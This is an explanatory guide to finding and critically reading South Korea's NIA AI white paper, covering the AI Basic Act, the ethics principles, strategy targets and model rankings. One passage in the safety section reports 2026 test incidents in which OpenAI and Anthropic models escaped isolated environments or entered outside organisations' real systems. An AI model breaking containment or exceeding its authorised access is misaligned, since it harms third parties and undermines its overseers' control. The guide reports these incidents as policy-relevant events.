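# The NIA AI White Paper (인공지능 백서): South Korea's review of AI policy and industry

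## What the white paper is and how to identify its editions

The NIA AI White Paper (인공지능 백서) is a review of artificial intelligence policy, regulation, industry and technology in South Korea and abroad. It is attributed to the National Information Society Agency (NIA, 한국지능정보사회진흥원), the public body that supports the Korean government on digital and AI policy.

A limited search in December 2026 found no edition of the NIA AI White Paper (인공지능 백서). Three web searches and one news search on the Korean title turned up no volume, contents page or press notice, but the only edition year included in the queries was 2025. Four more searches for an older NIA white paper on "informatization" (the Korean policy word for the spread of computing and networks through government and society) also found no edition. The search did not cover NIA's publication list, library catalogues or the English title,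 so an edition of the AI white paper may well exist. Until someone obtains a copy, its date, length, authors, chapters and terms of access are unknown, and NIA's role as publisher is unconfirmed. NIA's many other publications are not evidence of what the white paper contains.

### What a Korean white paper is for

A Korean white paper (백서) is an official, mostly retrospective review of a field and the policy on it, often published yearly. In British usage, a white paper sets out what a government proposes to do, often ahead of legislation.

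The year in a white paper's title can be later than the year it reviews. *Korea's 2024 National Cybersecurity White Paper* (2024), from the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), is a typical case. It opens with the ten main security issues of 2023 and also covers threat trends, the national framework and what each sector did. KISA announced it on 29 November 2024, about 11 months after the end of 2023.

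Six government bodies jointly published that volume, including the intelligence service and the science, interior and foreign ministries. KISA, whose website carries the announcement, was only a contributor. If an AI white paper was produced the same way, a ministry could be the formal publisher even though NIA compiled the text, and a catalogue search limited to NIA as publisher would miss it.

### NIA and its turn to AI

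NIA began in 1987 as the National Computerization Agency, according to the National Library of Korea. Its earlier Korean name was 한국정보화진흥원, which a bookseller's database still adds in brackets to its record for *국가 AI 경쟁력에 따른 OECD 국가 유형 분류* (2024), an article in an NIA journal. NIA's *History* lists "Launched the National Information Society Agency" under 2021, which probably marks the change to the present Korean name, so a search for older editions should cover both Korean names. NIA's founding provision can be checked in the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (지능정보화 기본법). The Ministry of Science and ICT, the most important ministry for AI policy, gave NIA its present AI mandate.

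AI became the agency's declared priority on 24 April 2024, when its then president, Hwang Jong-seong, presented a plan called "NIA 4.0". The Asia Business Daily's *NIA Director Hwang Jong-seong* has the figures. NIA would spend 25% of that year's budget of 686.9 billion won on AI, about 172 billion, and would reorganise around AI by 2027, with more than half of the budget going to AI projects. Hwang broke the 2024 money down as follows:

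- 112.4 billion won for national AI infrastructure
- 52.7 billion won for promoting the use of AI, including support for services that run on very large models
- 5.37 billion won for supporting national AI policy

Policy work, the part closest to writing a white paper, came to about 3% of the AI money. NIA mainly runs programmes, so its review of Korean AI policy would largely be a review of its own projects. This was already true before 2024. NIA's *History* lists the opening of 480 million items of AI training data in 2021, support for the national digital strategy in 2022 and support for a "Digital Bill of Rights" in 2023.

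At the same press conference, Hwang urged the National Assembly to pass the AI Basic Act, the general law on AI. He wanted it passed before the many specific laws. The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it in January 2025. NIA therefore publicly supported a law that any recent edition of the white paper has to describe.

### The AI policy centre

On 29 April 2026 the science ministry designated NIA as the AI policy centre (인공지능정책센터) under Article 11 of the AI Basic Act, and the centre opened on 30 June at NIA's office in Seoul. *AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발…NIA '인공지능정책센터' 출범* (한, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, is the fullest account. The centre has 59 staff in five teams. NIA's existing AI policy office runs it, according to the Electronic Times report *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다* (강, 2026), and the head of that office was expected to lead it. NIA's president,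 Kim Hyung-chul, said at the opening that NIA was the first and only public institution to receive the designation.

The centre has four functions, and each of them touches something that a white paper would report on.

The centre's first task is policy development. It supports the drafting of the national AI basic plan and its implementation plans, and helps ministries design and cost their projects for "AX", the Korean shorthand for AI transformation, meaning the adoption of AI across an organisation or sector. The current basic plan is the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). It came out in February 2026, two months before the centre was designated, so the centre as such did not contribute to it but will contribute to later plans.

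A second function is to measure how the spread of AI affects the economy, employment, industry, safety and inclusion. The centre plans to repeat the measurements to build time series, add surveys of public opinion, and develop the indicators itself. The same organisation will then help to design AX programmes and choose how to measure their effects.

Of the centre's functions, trend analysis is the closest to producing a white paper. The centre will publish reports on AI trends in Korea and abroad, and will supply Korean data to the Stanford AI Index and the Global AI Index, which compare countries' AI activity. The plan to supply data goes back to a dispute in 2024 over a Stanford report that found no foundation models (large general-purpose models) from Korean companies. The science ministry responded with a list of them, and NIA promised to give index-makers accurate information so that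 Korea would get what it called "proper evaluation". It is reasonable to correct such an error, but if a white paper quotes Korea's place in an index to which NIA supplied data, the ranking is not a fully independent check on NIA's own account.

In its legal research, the centre helps prepare the subordinate rules and guidelines under the AI Basic Act. 한 adds that the centre will also help run the procedure for confirming whether a system is "high-impact AI", the law's category for systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.

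The presumed reviewer therefore also advises the government under review. In an interview two weeks before the opening, 최 (2026), *김형철 한국지능정보사회진흥원(NIA)원장 “AI 강국 아키텍트 넘어 결과 격차 없는 기본사회 구현해야”*, Kim counted the science ministry, the interior ministry and the National Assembly among NIA's clients (고객). He also said that the government, in its second year of putting AI first, would soon have to answer for its results, and that he lost sleep over the thought that NIA might be missing where people expected it.

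The agency's other work in 2026 was consistent with this. In July it opened a discussion of the laws needed for an "AI basic society", which focused on medicine, education and labour and included the protection of rights as a theme (한, 2026, *NIA, 인간 중심 'AI 기본사회' 구현한다…법·제도 과제 논의*). In October Kim said at the National Assembly that NIA planned to expand the use of AI in the daily work of public institutions, open more public data and give more help to people who struggle with digital services (이, 2026, *NIA "공공 AI 전환 본격화…행정·대국민 서비스 혁신"*).

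NIA is well placed to describe the rules correctly because it helps to draft them, and it sees figures that outsiders do not. Its judgement of whether a policy worked deserves more caution, since NIA may have designed the policy, run the programme or chosen the indicator. Editions published before April 2026 predate NIA's formal designation, but not its advisory work.

### Where an edition might be

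The only trace of any NIA white paper is an entry for the National Information Society Agency's *National Informatization White Paper* on the website of EU Cyber Direct, a European research network on cyber policy. The entry has no date or contents list, and its one-sentence summary is about an informatization strategy for the "intelligent information society" in the context of the fourth industrial revolution. Korean policy documents used these terms heavily in the late 2010s, so the entry probably refers to an edition from around then.

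The series' Korean title is probably 국가정보화백서, later 국가지능정보화백서. It could be the forerunner of an AI white paper, the place where NIA's chapters on AI appeared before AI had its own volume, or a separate series that people have confused with an AI white paper. The contents pages of a few editions from 2018 onwards would show which is right. Until someone checks them, this series is the best place to start looking for the source of an old citation that gives only "the NIA white paper" as the title.

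The first place to look for editions is NIA's publication list, using the title 인공지능 백서 and each year from 2018 to 2026. The next is the catalogue of the National Library of Korea, whose report collections on informatization policy, electronic government and digital inclusion appear to hold NIA's output. Searching by title alone, without specifying a publisher, would also find any edition that a ministry issued.

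### Four checks, in order

**Publisher.** This check comes first because the most likely mistake is to confuse NIA's white paper with a private one. In July 2026 the Knowledge Research Group (KRG), a private market research and consulting firm, issued the "2026 대한민국 인공지능 산업 백서" (2026 Korean AI industry white paper). Someone who found it through a search engine could easily take it for the government's review, because its title includes the country, the year, "AI" and the word 백서. The contents also overlap. It gives considerable space to government policy, compares the AI strategies of the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the Middle East, and covers AX in the public sector, which is NIA's own field. However, according to *KRG, '2026 대한민국 인공지능 산업 백서' 발간* (방, 2026), the book is meant to help companies plan their investments. It includes market forecasts to 2030 and a survey of 217 Korean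 companies on their use of AI.

The same check rules out reports from the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi), which cover much of the same ground. One of them, *2024년 국내외 인공지능 산업 동향 연구* (이, 유 and colleagues, 2025), studies AI industry trends in Korea and overseas. It looks official because the science ministry's ICT promotion fund paid for it, but according to a notice at the front, the contents are the researchers' views and may differ from the ministry's position. An official white paper would not normally need such a notice. SPRi also publishes a monthly brief with a section on policy and law. The February 2025 issue (SPRi, 2025) opened with American export controls on AI chips, followed by the British government's AI action plan. A white paper would condense foreign news of this kind into a chapter.

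NIA's own titles all pass this first check, so the reader has to tell them apart by the kind of work. The newest is a glossary of 120 AI terms, the second in a yearly series, which NIA announced on 1 December 2026. 이데일리's *NIA, 올해 꼭 알아야 할 AI 용어 120개 정리* (2026) gives its full title as "AI 동향과 이슈로 살펴보는 AI 시대에 꼭 알아야 할 핵심용어 2026". The opening words mean "AI trends and issues", so a search for a yearly review can turn it up. NIA's "12 trends for 2026" looks ahead. NIA also has a quarterly journal, *정보화정책 (Informatization Policy)*, published since March 1994, which carried the 2024 article on the AI competitiveness of OECD countries. A database record that lists NIA first can make such an article look like an agency report, but it is academic research and its conclusions are its authors' own.

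The year in the title distinguishes one edition from the next, but it doesn't consistently show the period covered or the publication date. The 2024 cybersecurity white paper covers issues from 2023. The 2024 SPRi study covers 2024 itself and came out in April 2025. KRG released its 2026 book in the middle of 2026. A useful note on an AI white paper would therefore record the year in the title and the date of issue separately.

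The 2025 Regional Informatization White Paper (지역정보화백서) is easy to confuse with NIA's older series, whose title has 국가 (national) in place of 지역 (regional).

For anyone citing the white paper on law or strategy, the period an edition covers matters more than the year on its cover. The AI Basic Act passed the National Assembly in late December 2024, became law on its promulgation in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. If the AI white paper follows the cybersecurity pattern of reviewing the previous year, its 2025 edition would cover 2024, when the Act was still a bill until the last days of the year. Its 2026 edition would cover 2025, when the Act was law but not yet in force. Neither would cover the AI Action Plan or the opening of the policy centre, except perhaps in a late addition. The foreword or first chapter normally states the period. If neither does, the latest event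 in the policy chapter is a fair guide.

Korean government publications commonly have a registration number (발간등록번호) on the cover or imprint page, and books have an ISBN. Readers can use either number to match a PDF to a single edition, which is useful because Korean reports often circulate as copies on other people's websites. For example, a third-party site hosts a copy of the SPRi study, but readers can trace it to the institute by the number RE-189 on its cover. An ISSN identifies a whole series rather than one volume. An item with the ISSN 1598-3498 or 3022-4217 is from NIA's journal.

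## Reading what it says about safety and ethics

A chapter on "AI ethics" or "trust" in a Korean policy document may be about ethics (윤리), trustworthiness (신뢰성), safety (안전) or security (보안). The AI Basic Act also mixes these topics. In the official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Chapter IV is titled "Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Trustworthiness Assurance" but includes the safety duty for the largest models. No heading in the Act contains the word for security. A white paper with the same layout could have a long chapter on ethics and trustworthiness and almost nothing on whether people can keep control of advanced systems.

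### Four overlapping terms

Ethics is the widest term. The Act defines it as the standards everyone should follow in developing, providing and using AI, based on respect for human dignity, so that society is safe and trustworthy and protects people's rights, lives and property. That definition could cover almost anything, but in practice the word mostly covers harm to a person's dignity, autonomy, privacy or fair treatment, and social effects such as lost jobs and the unpaid use of creators' work.

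The government strategy *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (May 2021) defines trustworthiness as a set of standards for dealing with AI's risks and technical limits and for preventing side effects as its use spreads. The usual components are safety, explainability, transparency, robustness and fairness. The strategy mainly addresses harms from opaque decisions and biased data, and one aim was to make the public more willing to accept AI.

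The Korean word 신뢰성 can mean either trustworthiness or reliability. The official English version of the Act uses "trustworthiness", while Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, uses "reliability" for the same word in the government's new ethics principles. In 2021 safety was one part of 신뢰성, but the 2026 principles separate the two, and 신뢰성 is now closer to whether a system performs well enough for its purpose. Counting how often the word appears is therefore a poor way to measure attention to safety.

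Safety in the narrower sense means preventing serious harm from the system itself, such as a medical device failing or people losing control of a general-purpose model. Slides by Korea AISI (2025), the country's AI Safety Institute, match concerns to types of AI. For systems that judge people or situations, the concerns include fairness, responsibility for accidents and safety. For generative AI, they are plagiarism, fakes and a loss of cultural diversity. The slides list a possible future loss of human control only for general-purpose AI, so a chapter about hiring software and image generators could easily omit that concern.

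Security covers deliberate interference, such as break-ins, tampering and the theft of models or data. It also covers the misuse of AI to attack other systems. Korean law does not always separate security from safety. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization puts malfunctions, unauthorised access, logs and emergency shutdown under a single heading, "safety protection measures", and lets the science minister set the detailed measures. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the government had apparently not yet announced any.

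### What the AI Basic Act requires

The Act applies to businesses that develop AI and those that build it into products or services. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley, notes that these groups do not correspond to the EU's "providers" and "deployers". A white paper that compares the two laws should not treat the terms as equivalent.

The Act limits the high-impact category to a list of fields that covers energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loan decisions, transport, and decisions about public services. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the last two entries are the assessment of school pupils and any other field that a presidential decree adds.

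A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system is high-impact, Article 34 requires:

- a risk management plan
- a way to explain the system's results, as far as this is technically possible
- measures to protect users
- human oversight
- records of the safety measures

Article 35 only requires the business to make an effort to assess effects on basic rights. An edition that describes these impact assessments as mandatory overstates the law.

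Under the labelling rules in Article 31, businesses must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must mark generated output as AI-generated. For realistic fake sound, images and video, they must give a notice that users can clearly recognise, though the rules are more flexible for artistic works.

Article 32 is the provision closest to frontier safety. It applies to systems whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The Act leaves the threshold to its enforcement decree, and the ministry's draft of late 2025 put it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the decree now in force may differ. Korea AISI's slides show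 the same number beside the EU's law, whose threshold is 10²⁵, so it helps to check which law a passage is about.

The penalties are small. According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a guide for start-ups, a business that ignores an order to stop or correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won. Businesses can also be fined for failing to notify users in advance or to appoint a required domestic agent. A business that breaches the high-impact or safety duties is therefore fined only if it disobeys an order. Before the Act took effect, the ministry also said it would not impose fines for at least a year. If it keeps to that, there will be no fines before late January 2027.

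Some details in an account written in 2025 may also be out of date, because amendments followed in October 2025 and on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect.

### The ethics texts of 2020 and 2026

Article 27 of the Act provides for national ethics principles, which the government finalised on 21 August 2026 and announced three days later. They succeeded the ethics standards of 23 December 2020, which Han describes in English in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*. The clearest short account of the new principles is 정 (2026), *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*.

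| | 2020 standards (윤리기준) | 2026 principles (윤리원칙) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | Human dignity; public good of society; technology that serves its proper purpose | Human dignity; public good of society; sustainability of humanity |
| Lower level | Ten requirements | Seven principles |
| In both | Privacy, accountability, safety, transparency | Privacy, accountability, safety, transparency |
| In one only | Human rights, respect for diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management | Human-centredness, fairness and inclusiveness, reliability |

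Human rights was a separate requirement in 2020 but is not a separate principle now, although human dignity and human-centredness partly cover it. 최 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* that the first draft in May 2026 omitted accountability, and that the government added it after receiving 116 written comments.

The ministry's press release of December 2020 had already listed users among those who should follow the standards, together with government, public bodies and companies, although Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) presents the inclusion of users alongside developers as the main change. The new text adds detail. 박 (2026), in *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'*, a summary on a Korean software developers' forum, counts 20 statements of principle, each with a table of roles. The tables contain 126 items: 41 for suppliers, 36 for users and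 49 for government and society.

The principles are not binding, and Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that there are no sanctions for ignoring them. An industry official said companies had to do most of these things anyway. The principles could still have an effect through the ethics standards of individual sectors, which are meant to be based on them. The ministry plans a commentary, checklists for companies and teaching materials. Until those exist, a claim in any edition that the principles have changed company behaviour needs evidence.

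An edition covering 2025 or earlier can describe only the 2020 standards, unless it has a late addition. If the edition calls them 윤리원칙, readers may confuse them with the 2026 text.

### Frontier risks and the AI Safety Institute

The preface to the *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) lists over-reliance on AI, weaker human autonomy, fair payment for data and creative work, changes in jobs, disinformation, and the burden on resources and the environment, but not loss of control.

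When the government presented the principles, however, it cited incidents that the developers had made public, which 박 describes in detail. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find unknown software flaws and develop attacks on them. Between April and July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, found an unknown flaw in the testing infrastructure, got out of the isolated environment and breached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After a configuration error, Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, treated the real systems of outside organisations as simulated targets and entered them.

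Any edition that covers 2026 should discuss these incidents, because they involve dangerous capabilities and a failure of containment, and the government used them to justify its ethics policy. An edition that summarised only the preface would miss them. Earlier editions have to be judged differently. A review of 2024, for example, should at least discuss the safety of the most advanced models, since South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May that year.

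A reader with a searchable PDF can start with a keyword search, which takes a few minutes. Useful terms for frontier risks include 통제 상실 (loss of control), 위험 역량 (dangerous capabilities), 악용 (misuse), and 프런티어 or 첨단 AI (frontier AI). Terms for more familiar subjects include 편향 (bias), 개인정보 (personal data), 딥페이크 (deepfakes), and 환각 (false output that a model presents as fact). The number of pages on each subject is more informative than the number of hits, since one table can repeat a word twenty times. The location of the passages also matters, because if loss of control comes up only in summaries of foreign news, the edition has little information on what South Korea is doing about it.

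Most of the Korean work on these risks is probably done at the AI Safety Institute (인공지능안전연구소). It opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and Article 12 of the Act now gives it a legal basis. The Act tasks it with analysing risks, developing criteria and methods for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries. The ministry has the power to investigate companies and issue orders.

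A white paper that describes only the institute's mandate and international meetings shows little more than that the institute exists. It would be more useful to know which models the institute tested, whether it had access before release, what it found and whether a developer changed anything as a result.

### Critics from two sides

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the case against the Act from industry's side. ITIF approves of much of the law, including the national plan and the support for data and computing, but argues that the regulatory part misjudges where the risks come from and could undermine the rest.

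ITIF says the definition of an AI system is so broad that it could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. It argues that labels and watermarks are technically fragile and do not stop disinformation or copyright infringement, so they may give people a false sense of safety. It would replace the paperwork on high-impact AI with measurable performance standards set by the ministry responsible for each sector. It would also drop the computing threshold, arguing that training computation does not reliably predict risk. It wants the AI Safety Institute to test systems after deployment.

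The argument about paperwork is good, because a company can have complete records and a bad system. The proposal on computing is weaker. A computing threshold is a crude way to choose which models need scrutiny, but it can be applied before release. The 2026 incidents happened during testing, so checks that begin only after deployment would come too late for that kind of failure.

Jinbonet, a Korean digital rights group, thinks the Act regulates too little. In its February 2025 report, Chang and colleagues object that the Act bans no uses of AI, defines high-impact AI too narrowly, has weak penalties, gives affected people too few rights and remedies, and exempts defence and national security systems.

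Much of the report is about the government's own use of AI, where citizens cannot choose another provider. No single body keeps track of the systems in use, so it is hard to find out what they are and what they do. The examples include crime prediction by the police, the detection of welfare fraud, and an immigration project that gave developers facial recognition data without people's consent. Under the guidelines on electronic government services, agencies need only "strive" to guarantee the right to refuse a service, object or ask for an explanation. Chang and colleagues want a public register of AI systems and human rights impact assessments.

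*AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (전, 2025), a paper for a free-market think tank, reports that companies fear the high-impact category is defined so vaguely that it could apply very widely. Jinbonet fears that the category will miss systems that hurt people. Both fears are reasonable because the wording is vague. The decree, the guidelines and the first confirmation decisions will show which is closer to the truth, and an edition from 2026 or later should report them.

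The government has responded to industry mainly by delaying fines. ITIF asked for a grace period, and the ministry announced one. The larger changes did not happen, and the articles on transparency, safety and high-impact AI all remain in the Act after the January 2026 amendment. The ministry generally defends regulation by arguing that it helps adoption. Choi Woo-seok, a ministry official, said in August 2026 that making good use of AI requires easing the public's concerns first.

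It says less about rights. The interior ministry published a draft guide to public-sector AI in 2021 but had not adopted it by the end of 2024. When Chang and colleagues asked why, the ministry replied that it was preparing a wider strategy and would write guidelines to go with it. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개* (김, 2026) reports that civil society groups responded to the draft ethics principles in August 2026 by again asking for protection of basic rights and a procedure for redress. The final principles are voluntary, so they cannot give anyone an enforceable remedy. On 1 September, speakers at an administrative law seminar still argued that people should be able to get an explanation of a public-sector AI decision and object to it, according to the Electronic Times report *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야* (2026).

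A balanced edition gives both sets of objections and the reasons behind them, rather than only mentioning "concerns". The rights side needs closer checking because NIA supports the adoption of AI in public institutions, so Jinbonet's criticism applies to its own work. Readers can check this in the chapter on public-sector AI, which should cover how many systems are in use, who keeps the list, and how a citizen can challenge a decision.

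## Checking its account of Korean strategy and industry

Korean AI strategies contain dates, quantities and the names of responsible ministries, so a chapter on strategy is easier to check than one on ethics. A good place to start is the latest strategy document the chapter describes, because its account of policy ends there.

### The sequence of strategies

The government issued the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (인공지능 국가전략) on 17 December 2019. Its 100 tasks covered three areas: building an AI ecosystem, using AI widely and keeping AI people-centred. The targets for 2030 were third place in the world for digital competitiveness, tenth place for quality of life, and economic gains of up to 455 trillion won. All three targets depend on much more than AI, so a better ranking would be weak evidence that the strategy had worked.

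The computing plan of 20 February 2025 is narrower. The National AI Committee adopted it a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model and reported using only 2,000 processors of a fairly modest type. South Korea as a whole had 1,961 of the stronger H100 chips in 2023, according to the plan itself, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025). Its main targets were:

- 10,000 advanced GPUs (the processors that train and run AI models) by the end of 2025
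- 18,000 by the middle of 2026, including 8,000 in a new national supercomputer
- a national AI computing centre costing 2 trillion won, with domestic AI chips reaching a 50% share by 2030
- a language model at the top global level, from a "World Best LLM" project for a few selected teams

The plan also included about 1 trillion won for research on artificial general intelligence, which it describes as AI at the level of a skilled adult. In February 2025 the money had only been requested, and the feasibility review was still under way. An edition of the white paper that lists the trillion won as 2025 spending is wrong.

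The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) began work on 8 September 2025. Its name adds one word, 전략 (strategy), to its predecessor's. If a chapter mentions only the older committee, its coverage probably ends before that date. The goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers doesn't help date a chapter, because it was already in the February plan.

The new Committee announced a draft of the AI Action Plan on 15 December 2025 and took public comments until 4 January, as Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day* reports. It confirmed the final version on 25 February 2026, with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries. An edition covering 2025 could describe only the draft, and its totals may differ. The final plan has three policy axes and twelve fields:

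| Policy axis | Fields, with the number of pages on each | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| AI innovation ecosystem | Computing and data, the "AI highway" (17); next-generation technology (6); talent (18); AI models (8); regulatory reform (11) | 60 |
| AI transformation across the country | Industry (24); public sector (22); regions (8); culture (5); defence (13) | 72 |
| Contribution to a global AI basic society | AI basic society, meaning welfare, work, health and education (26); international initiatives (7) | 33 |

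### How targets change between documents

A white paper can quote a target correctly and still mislead, because later documents often reword it. In February 2025, for example, the target for domestic chips was 50% by 2030. The ministries' follow-up paper of 15 April 2025 changed this to "up to 50%", which any smaller share would also satisfy. The Action Plan's recommendation contains no percentage. It requires the science ministry to write an adoption plan by the end of 2026 and buy the chips in stages until the end of 2030. An edition that gives "50% by 2030" as current policy is using the most ambitious of the three versions.

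The deadline for the GPU target was moved earlier. The Action Plan's background text refers to an existing plan for at least 50,000 GPUs by 2030, but the recommendation below it sets the deadline at the end of 2028. An edition of the white paper could therefore quote either date from the plan accurately.

GPU counts are also hard to compare without knowing the type of chip. The February 2025 plan assumed that a team developing its own model would need 2,000 H100s. By August 2026 the government was planning to give each remaining team about 1,000 B200s, which are newer and much faster, so halving the number of chips did not halve the support. Cost figures are hard to compare for the same reason. The February plan put 10,000 H100s at about 0.8 trillion won, while the April paper budgeted 1.46 trillion for 10,000 "advanced" GPUs. The second figure may include newer chips, servers and the software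 to run them, so the difference does not prove an overrun.

The April paper gives around 2027 as the opening date for the national computing centre, but the February plan set an early start to its services for 2025. Services could start before the centre opened because the first GPUs were to go into rented space in private data centres. If an edition describes the centre as "in operation" in 2025 or 2026, the reader should check whether that means the building or the rented space.

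### Separating plans from results

Of the Action Plan's 326 recommendations, 266 have deadlines by the end of 2026. The first 81 were due by the end of March, about five weeks after the Committee confirmed the plan, and another 185 are due by the end of December. The remaining 60 are due in 2027 or later. An edition covering 2026 should therefore be able to report how many of the 266 the ministries completed.

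That number would still be a poor measure of success, because many of the recommendations only require a ministry to write another plan. The first task in the document is typical, because the science ministry could meet every deadline without buying any GPUs. It had until the end of March 2026 to plan how to use the new GPUs and until the end of June to survey those already in the country, and it has until the end of December to decide who gets them.

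Recommendations that should produce visible results are better tests. A national institute for AI in science was due to open by the end of March 2026, and a "national superintelligence institute" (국가 초지능 연구소, a working title) for work on artificial general intelligence was due by the end of December. An edition covering 2026 should report whether each opened, and with what staff and budget.

Two security tasks that the plan gives the National Intelligence Service deserve the same check. The first, due by the middle of 2027, is to build a system in which private security firms and white-hat hackers test public-sector AI. The second, which has no deadline, is to prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse.

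The Committee published its own list of results in 2026, which Digital Today reported. Much of it is preparation:

- the Action Plan itself, after 559 public comments
- about 300 subcommittee meetings
- an agreement between ministries on four tasks concerning copyright and AI training
- directions for redesigning government computer systems after a fire at the Daejeon data centre in September 2025
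- an investment forum with the United Arab Emirates

The most useful item on the list is the government's 4 March disclosure of its AI budget, which allocated 9.9 trillion won to 741 projects in 41 ministries. Readers can use it to check whether a programme in the white paper was funded. The list also mentions 134 disaster recovery systems, but the government was still planning to build them that year.

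The Committee drew up a roadmap, which the Action Plan had required by the end of March 2026, for a scheme that lets outside hackers legally look for security flaws and report them. A pilot is due by December, and the legal changes are due in 2027. If an edition says that South Korea "introduced" the scheme in early 2026, that is an error, because only the roadmap had been drawn up by then. The scheme's results can be judged by the number of organisations taking part and the number of flaws they fixed.

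박 (2026), in *[ET톡] 국가인공지능'성과'위원회*, a newspaper column, gives a less favourable account of delivery than the Committee's list. Its title replaces "strategy" in the Committee's name with "results". 박 argues that the government's AI policy lost momentum during a gap of about three months, after Ha Jung-woo resigned as the president's senior secretary for AI and the Committee's then vice-chair also left for politics. Ha returned at the start of September as the Committee's full-time vice-chair and promised to prove himself by results. The column has no figures on delays, so it cannot show that any particular task was late. But because of the gap it describes, an edition covering the summer of 2026 should give completion dates for that period, not only a general statement that work continued.

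The national model project has a clearer record. It grew out of the "World Best LLM" idea, and its aim is now a Korean model at about 95% of the level of the world's best. As of August 2026, teams from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the second evaluation, and the government planned to choose the final two in early 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*. 이, a professor at Korea University, thinks the Korean models are improving quickly but the leading foreign models are improving faster, leaving a considerable gap.

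A claim that a Korean model has "reached 95%" is incomplete without the foreign model used for comparison, the tests and the date. The best model in January may be well behind by December, so a Korean team could meet the target against January's best model but miss it against December's.

이 also worries about overlap. The government was considering a separate programme for frontier AI, although the existing project already aims at world-class performance. He would combine them into one continuous project and reconsider whether to keep eliminating teams, since splitting limited resources may leave each team too small to compete. He acknowledges that competition also has benefits. Readers could easily miss the overlap in a white paper that describes the programmes in separate chapters, so it is worth checking whether the same companies, GPUs and budgets appear twice.

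### How the emphasis moves between editions

The simplest way to compare two editions is to count the pages on each subject and compare any change with the change in government strategy. The February 2025 plan had three parts, with computing first. In the Action Plan a year later, the longest field is the AI basic society, at 26 pages, while AI models have 8. If welfare and public services expand by a similar amount in the white paper, the editors most likely followed the government's priorities. If computing still fills most of the chapter in an edition covering 2026, they may have updated an older text.

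Readers can also use the division of work between ministries to look for gaps in the White Paper. The science ministry leads on 121 of the 326 recommendations, followed by education with 32, industry with 31, the interior ministry with 25 and defence with 23. Because NIA works closely with the science ministry, it might cover that ministry's recommendations in much more detail than the other 205. Defence and intelligence are the most likely gaps, because there is less public information on them.

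The topic of AI safety can move between chapters without any change in policy. The February 2025 plan listed the AI Safety Institute under disasters and public safety, next to AI for security cameras, with 3.6 billion won for international cooperation and related work that year. A reader who checked only the sections on models or regulation would have missed it.

### Model counts and other rankings

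Rankings need three pieces of information: who counted, what they counted and for which period. The number of AI models from each country shows why. Official and semi-official Korean documents contain at least three versions:

| Who counted | What | Period | United States | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for Stanford's AI Index 2025 | "Notable" models | 2024 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
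| SPRi | "Very large" models | 2020–2024 | 128 | 95 | 14 |
| Stanford, as cited in the February 2025 plan | Foundation models | Count of May 2024, period not given | 133 | 55 | 10 |

The first row comes from *AI Index 2025 주요 내용과 시사점* (안, 임 and colleagues, 2025), a summary by researchers at SPRi. Epoch AI, a research group, chose 62 models from 2024 for their technical, historical or academic importance. The SPRi count, which covers 271 models, appears in *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a paper from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation on the present government's AI policy.

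The two counts use different criteria. Epoch AI selects models for their influence, so a small model can qualify and a huge one can be left out. SPRi's category depends on scale, so a company with enough computing power can enter it without producing anything influential. The counts also cover different periods, five years for SPRi and one for the AI Index.

South Korea's share is 1.6% in the first count and 5.2% in the second. Dividing SPRi's 14 models by five to get a yearly figure would not make the two comparable, because the models may not be spread evenly over the years and the categories would still differ. Both counts can be right. The first suggests that Korean models had little international influence in 2024, and the second suggests that Korean companies had built a number of large models.

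The AI Index figure is also fragile because it counts only one Korean model, so a single decision about what to include could double it or reduce it to zero. That model was LG's EXAONE 3.5 32B, which Epoch AI registered on 9 December 2024. Epoch AI added another LG model in March 2025, too late for the report.

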